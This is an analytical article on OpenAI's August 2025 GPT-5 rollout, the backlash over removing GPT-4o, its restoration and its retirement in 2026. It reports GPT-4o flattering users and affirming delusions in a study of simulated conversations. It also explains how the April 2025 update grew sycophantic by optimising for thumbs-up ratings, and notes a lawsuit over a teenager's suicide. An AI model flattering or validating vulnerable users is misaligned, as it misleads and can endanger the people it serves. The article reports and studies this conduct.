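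The test also ran through the API, which matters. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, half through the API and half in ChatGPT itself, with research assistants pasting in each message by hand. Another language model played a user drawn to conspiracies, grandiose ideas or pseudoscience. The research assistants then graded each reply for bad behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and for good behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

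In ChatGPT, GPT-4o scored three times as high as GPT-5 for bad behaviour. Through the API, GPT-4o's score was nearly double its ChatGPT score. API results, including those of Keeman and Keeman, are therefore an unreliable guide to what ChatGPT users experienced. GPT-5 was only slightly better on good behaviour, and it still flattered users and rarely challenged them. The threefold gap is large, although there were just 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, and the two human graders agreed only moderately.

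Users were right that GPT-5 treated them differently, and some of what they missed was flattery, a fault that OpenAI had set out to correct. But a novelist who preferred GPT-4o's prose, or a business whose prompts no longer worked, had a valid complaint unrelated to flattery.

### For and against restoring GPT-4o

The best reason to bring GPT-4o back was that removing a model suddenly is itself harmful. Casey Fiesler, a professor whose comments Willison reported, thought it right for ChatGPT to be more careful with personal questions, but that people who already relied on it for such advice could be hurt by losing it without warning. Restoring the model would also let people finish their work and compare GPT-5 with it at their own pace.

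But OpenAI would be returning a model with known weaknesses to a group that probably included some of the people most at risk from them. Delay could also make the problem harder to solve. Naito argues that once many users are attached to a model, the company has less and less room to change it, even for safety reasons. In November 2025, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as roon wrote that "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon", in a post that was later deleted.

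These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the harm of sudden removal justifies a transition period and the safety concern justifies ending that period on a known date. In August OpenAI provided a transition period but no end date. A spokesperson told Sherwood News that OpenAI had originally removed GPT-4o to spare users a confusing choice of models. That public explanation did not involve safety, and OpenAI left the model available to developers throughout.

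Lawsuits over GPT-4o have since strengthened the safety concern. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in late August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT. Kirgis and colleagues note several suits and cite the Raines' filing, which alleges that OpenAI's testing of GPT-5 was also badly inadequate for this kind of harm. Adam died in April, before GPT-5 was released, so his case bears on GPT-4o's safety, not on the effects of restoring it.

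### The reversal in August 2025

OpenAI agreed to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers about a day after the launch. During the Reddit AMA, which began at 11 a.m. Pacific time on 8 August, users pressed so hard for the model that Altman said OpenAI was "looking into" letting Plus subscribers keep it, according to *Sam Altman addresses ‘bumpy’ GPT-5 rollout, bringing 4o back*. Before noon he wrote, "ok, we hear you all on 4o," and promised to bring it back for them. He added that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to support it.

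That evening Altman wrote that OpenAI had "for sure underestimated" how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people, though he maintained that GPT-5 performed better in most ways. In a later post, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, he called it a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that users "depended on in their workflows". He thus conceded the practical complaint, but described the emotional one as something he had noticed, without saying that OpenAI had wronged those users.

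On 12 August OpenAI restored GPT-4o, which it had retired on 7 August, to the model picker for everyone on a paid plan. "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice," Altman wrote. Free users did not regain access. Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* complained that anyone who wanted a lost companion back now had to pay $20 a month, which left out many vulnerable people.

OpenAI also tried to make GPT-5 more likeable by giving it a warmer personality on 15 August. Altman had said this personality should annoy most users less than GPT-4o's. GPT-5.1, released in November, was warmer still. Around that release, the negative share of Reddit posts fell by 4.3 points, less than half of the earlier rise, and Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that people were complaining less rather than praising more. The added warmth revived an earlier worry, and Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT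 more personality* (2025) warned that a friendlier chatbot could be dangerous for isolated users.

Subscribers who selected GPT-4o didn't always get it. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional, whatever the user had chosen. This was a reasonable precaution, given GPT-4o's record with users in crisis, but it took the model away when attached users most wanted it. In Wu's sample, about a fifth of the posts with a specific demand contained objections to this kind of intervention.

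### The retirement in February 2026

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said it had restored the model because some Plus and Pro users needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It argued that newer models now met those needs, and said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

Individual users had fifteen days to prepare for losing GPT-4o, even if they had organised their work or evenings around it. That is hard to describe as "plenty of notice". Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep the model in their custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task, until 3 April, 64 days after the announcement, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

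The 0.1% figure is also less informative than it looks. OpenAI gave it as a share of "users", most of whom were on the free plan and couldn't choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. It is also a daily figure, so it leaves out most people who used GPT-4o only once or twice a week. And OpenAI had influenced the figure by making newer models the default and moving some emotional conversations to other models.

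Even 2% is a small minority, so OpenAI was probably right that most subscribers had moved on. But 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could still be about 800,000 people, since the service had more than 800 million weekly users by October 2025, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. The number would be lower if OpenAI based the percentage on daily users. The 0.1% figure also doesn't measure how many free users would have kept GPT-4o if they could, or how much the model mattered to those who did keep it.

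GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026 mattered a great deal to some users. Posts under #keep4o peaked around then, exceeding their August 2025 high. OpenAI did not reverse its decision this time. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for 641 days, including the few that August when most users couldn't access it, and had been the default for 451 of them.

Developers could still use a version of GPT-4o through the API, but not quite the one people missed. OpenAI had offered the ChatGPT version as chatgpt-4o-latest, which it removed on 17 February, four days after the retirement. The most recent fixed version still available when Wu wrote dated from November 2024, before the updated versions that ChatGPT users had talked to for most of 2025.

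## What did Altman admit, and did OpenAI change how it releases models?

### The dinner with reporters

On 14 August, a week after the launch, OpenAI invited ten reporters to dinner with Altman in San Francisco. Lightcap, Turley and the company's press staff also attended. Everything said before dessert was on the record, which is unusual for a technology chief executive. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* welcomed the openness but also called it damage control.

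The Verge and Platformer quoted Altman's admission differently. The Verge's report, whose opening appears in OODA Loop's *I talked to Sam Altman about the GPT-5 launch fiasco*, quoted him as saying, "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout." Platformer's version was "I think we definitely screwed some things up in the rollout." Its reporter was working from handwritten notes taken in a loud restaurant. The difference hardly matters, because in both versions Altman admits to getting some things wrong in the rollout but admits no fault in the model.

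A second, more important discrepancy is that The Verge reported Altman as saying API traffic doubled in 48 hours, while Platformer reported that API revenue roughly doubled in that time. Traffic can double without revenue doing so, for instance if customers move to a cheaper model. Traffic is the safer reading, since Altman had already written on 8 August that it had about doubled.

In his defence, Altman also said that ChatGPT was reaching a new high in users every day, that OpenAI had run out of GPUs (the chips that run its models), and that "a lot of users really do love the model switcher". But he said OpenAI now better understood what was involved in changing a product for "hundreds of millions of people in one day".

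Platformer reports that OpenAI had assumed just about everyone would be happy with a better model and had not considered the bonds some people had formed with GPT-4o. Altman felt "not an ounce" of grief for the old model. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he put the share of users with an unhealthy relationship to the chatbot at "way under" 1%. With 700 million weekly users, 1% would be 7 million people, and 0.1% would be 700,000.

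### What he conceded and what he defended

Much of what Altman admitted that week concerned execution. The router had broken, and tired staff had got the charts wrong. iPhone in Canada's *Sam Altman Talks GPT-5 Launch Mistakes and Future Plans* (2025) reports that he repeated this explanation at the dinner. These admissions were fairly easy to make, because a company can repair a router and redraw a chart without changing its plans.

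Altman also admitted, more damagingly, that OpenAI had underestimated how much GPT-4o meant to its users and that withdrawing it suddenly was a mistake. The plan itself was flawed, and would have caused a backlash even if the router had worked perfectly.

Altman's lesson about "one day" could mean that OpenAI should upgrade people more slowly, warn them first, or leave the old model in place, and he didn't say which. The phrase also isn't quite accurate, since access spread over about three days. In a post on 8 August, which Willison reproduced, Altman wrote that OpenAI had "expected some bumpiness as we roll out so many things at once". So the company knew that combining the changes was risky and went ahead.

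Altman did not concede that the router was a bad idea, and OpenAI told users on 12 August that most of them would still want "Auto". He also does not seem to have withdrawn or apologised for his claims for GPT-5, although Axios had contrasted his promise of PhD-level intelligence, even for free users, with users' complaints about basic tasks. By October he was arguing against GPT-5's critics in a WIRED interview titled *Sam Altman Says the GPT-5 Haters Got It All Wrong* (2025). WIRED called the launch "somewhat of a disaster" and judged that critics objected most to the gap between the product and years of inflated expectations.

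### The fuller account of spring 2025

OpenAI had explained an earlier failure, the sycophantic GPT-4o update, much better. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, noticed a problem by that Sunday, and began withdrawing it the next day. Its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admitted "We fell short" but explained little. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. Willison (2025), who had found the first post thin, compared the second to a good post-mortem, the report engineers write after an outage to explain what failed and why.

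The second post explained that OpenAI trains a model by scoring its answers on several measures and adjusting it towards answers that score well. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes reward agreement, so the new score probably weakened the influence of the one that had been limiting flattery. Changes to memory and training data may have contributed, though each had looked beneficial by itself.

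OpenAI also said that its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, but that some expert testers had thought the model "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company sided with the trial users over the expert testers and wrote that "this was the wrong call". It promised to let bad behaviour block a launch, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes offer volunteers an early "alpha" version, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

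OpenAI doesn't appear to have published anything like this about August. Its release notes for 12 and 15 August list what changed but not why. Its January 2026 post explains why it restored GPT-4o, but that is only a small part of what happened. Outsiders still don't know what broke the router, who decided to remove eight models without notice, or whether anyone at OpenAI objected. Details like these were the most useful part of the May post.

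One possible reason for the difference is that OpenAI withdrew a faulty product in April and had to say what was wrong with it. In August it was keeping GPT-5, so it could respond to each complaint by adjusting a setting.

The May post also makes the surprise in August harder to excuse. In it, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", that it had a responsibility to adjust, and that there was no such thing as a "small" launch. Three months later, it made a very large launch without warning most users.

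### Four promises

Altman and OpenAI made several commitments in the week after the launch. The table lists four complaints and what happened after each, mostly according to OpenAI's release notes.

| Subject | Commitment in August 2025 | What followed | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model names | Show more clearly which model is answering | ChatGPT names the model if the user asks | Partly |
| Control of reasoning | Make it easier to turn on by hand | "Thinking" option in August 2025, choice of thinking time in September | Yes |
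| Usage limits | Raise them for Plus, with a warning that they might change | Higher limits from 12 August | Yes, but OpenAI never promised stable limits |
| Retirement | Give "plenty of notice" before removing GPT-4o | 15 days' notice | Hardly |

In September 2025, despite OpenAI's commitment on model names, subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o found that another model was answering some of their messages. OpenAI said on 3 October that the router had been sending conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models. The company said it would now send many of these conversations to an updated version of GPT-5's fast model, which handled them as well and answered sooner. ChatGPT would continue to tell users which model was active "when asked".

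But users wouldn't think to ask unless they already suspected a switch. OpenAI had a good safety reason to change the model, but a much weaker reason not to label the change. A label might feel like a rejection to someone in distress, but OpenAI didn't make that argument. People who had paid to choose a model could reasonably feel deceived.

OpenAI did better at giving users control over reasoning, with one lapse. On 10 January 2026 it shortened the thinking time for two of the four settings and accidentally shortened a third, "Extended", which people choose when they want a more thorough answer. It restored that setting on 4 February, 25 days later, and the release notes didn't mention any of the changes until then. The disclosure was frank, but OpenAI had promised in May 2025 to announce even subtle changes.

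### The router's later history

OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users on 11 December 2025, four months after making it the centre of the launch. It did the same for subscribers to Go, a cheaper plan it had introduced in August. Both groups then got the fast model unless they selected "Thinking" from a menu.

OpenAI said it did this "to maximize choice", but Gizmodo reported that the motive was the cost of the extra reasoning the router had caused. Cost is the more convincing explanation, because OpenAI could have offered more choice by keeping the router and adding an off switch. Hardly any free users had selected a reasoning model before GPT-5, so most of them probably went back to using none.

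OpenAI phased out the router more slowly for subscribers. In March 2026 it moved "Auto" from the main menu into a configuration panel, and in June it replaced the model names in the picker with levels of effort such as "Instant", "Medium" and "High". On 6 August 2026 it gave Plus and Pro users a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that handles both quick replies and long reasoning in one model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). Users control how much it reasons with a slider. OpenAI had said at the launch of GPT-5 that it planned to combine the two abilities in a single model in the near future.

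Goldman had suggested in August 2025 that routers might be the future of AI despite the backlash. In ChatGPT, at least, using a router to choose between a fast model and a reasoning model turned out to be temporary.

Free users got GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, with unlimited text chats and a "Think" button. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* objected that free users no longer had access to OpenAI's best reasoning models. OpenAI replied that Luna was better than the model it replaced, which The Decoder accepted. Both are right, but OpenAI gave up the best argument for the router, which was that it gave advanced reasoning to people who would never pay for it or look for it in a menu.

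### Notice before retirement

OpenAI's clearest change after August 2025 was to stop removing a main model on the day it released the next one. When it released GPT-5.1 in November, it said GPT-5 would stay available for three months so that people could "compare and transition" at their own pace. It has kept to roughly that interval since. The table shows the number of days between a successor's release and the older model's removal from ChatGPT. The date for GPT-5.5 comes from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of OpenAI's notes.

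| Older model | Successor arrived | Older model removed | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and seven others | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-5 | 12 November 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 93 days |
| GPT-5.1 | 11 December 2025 | 11 March 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 March 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 101 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 July 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 97 days |

On 12 June 2026 OpenAI stated the practice as a general 90-day rule. The backlash probably led to the practice, because OpenAI used to replace models overnight. In May 2025 GPT-4.1 mini replaced GPT-4o mini in the model picker on the day it was released, and in June o3-pro replaced o1-pro the same way. Few people seem to have minded, which may be partly why OpenAI expected no trouble in August.

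The rule covers how long a model stays available after its successor appears, but not how much notice users get before it is removed. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI gave users 90 days' notice for o3 but only about 30 for GPT-4.5, and didn't explain the difference beyond saying that few people used either. The overlap also mainly helps subscribers. When GPT-5.5's fast model became the default in May 2026, for example, only paying users could keep the previous one.

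It also isn't always clear which model counts as a successor. On 23 November 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol would leave ordinary chats on 23 December. MacRumors (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol began reaching those chats that same day in November. If GPT-6.2 Sol is the successor, the overlap is 30 days. If the successor is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI introduced in September, the overlap is more than 100 days.

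On the day in August 2025 that OpenAI removed eight models without warning, it told users of Standard Voice Mode, an older way of talking to ChatGPT aloud, that they had 30 days left. People complained during those 30 days, and in September OpenAI kept the feature because it was "special to some folks". It will now end on 11 December 2026, according to OpenAI's *Примітки до релізу*, the Ukrainian edition of its release notes. The notice period gave OpenAI time to find out who cared about the feature before removing it. Giving the same 30 days' notice for GPT-4o would probably have prevented the worst of the backlash.

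### How OpenAI introduced later models

OpenAI has also released its strongest models more gradually, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the GPT-5 launch. It released GPT-5.6 to selected partners on 26 June 2026 and to the public on 9 July. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that OpenAI staggered the release because the US government asked it to.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages because it judged that the model's cybersecurity capabilities had reached the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The release began on 3 September 2026 with a limited set of organisations, and OpenAI planned to add subscribers over the following days, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. Enterprise customers had to switch the model on themselves. Older models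 remained available, including GPT-5.5, which stayed in ChatGPT for another six weeks, so nobody had to rely on Astra from its first day.

GPT-5.1 is better evidence that OpenAI learned from the August launch, because no government request or dangerous capability explains how the company released it. Paying users got the model first and free users got it later, while Enterprise and Edu customers could turn on early access. This order was much the same as for GPT-5, but OpenAI added a three-month period in which people could return to the previous model.

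The August launch is mostly evidence about OpenAI's product planning and shows little about its safety testing. A company could test carefully for dangerous behaviour before a release and still handle the withdrawal of an old model badly, or the reverse. The sycophantic update of April 2025 is evidence about testing, since OpenAI overrode its own testers' doubts. The two issues overlap in users' attachment to GPT-4o, which was both a reason people wanted the model back and a known risk.

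### The critics' lessons and the reply

Critics were right that OpenAI changed too much at once. On 7 August it introduced a new model, a router and new usage limits, and removed eight models. It also changed voice mode and added four optional personalities and a choice of accent colours. This made it hard to tell which change had caused the complaints that followed.

Each fault was worse because Plus subscribers had no older model to fall back on. If o3 had still been in the model picker, they could have used it for the afternoon while OpenAI repaired the router. Pro subscribers could do this, so OpenAI already had a way to offer older models.

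OpenAI's tests also seem to have missed how attached some users were to GPT-4o. In a typical trial, a company gives some people the new model and checks whether they like it as much as others like the old one. If 99 people in 100 slightly prefer the new model and one is distraught, a company that looks only at the average will launch. A trial that leaves the old model available also can't measure how people react to losing it. OpenAI could have tested that by hiding GPT-4o from a small group for a week, but it hasn't said whether it tried.

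OpenAI did release GPT-5 in stages, but staging helps only if the company stops when something breaks. The router failed on the first day, and OpenAI still moved every Free, Plus, Pro and Team user to GPT-5 within about two days. Only Enterprise and Edu customers benefited much from the staging, because they got access last, when most of the repairs were in place.

OpenAI deserves more credit for how quickly it made those repairs. It restored GPT-4o and raised the limits within five days, and few companies of its size reverse themselves in public that fast.

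The growth in use proves less than Altman suggested. Geek News Central's *Sam Altman Says Open AI “Totally Screwed Up Some Things”* (2025), quoting CNBC, notes that the software companies Cursor, Vercel and Factory made GPT-5 the default in some products within a week. But developers reached the model through the API, which had no router and still offered the old models, so their enthusiasm is good evidence for the model but almost none for the rollout. The record number of ChatGPT users is more relevant, but the service was growing quickly anyway, and the count includes people who logged in to complain about GPT-5. The number of subscribers who cancelled that week would have been more informative, but Altman didn't give it.
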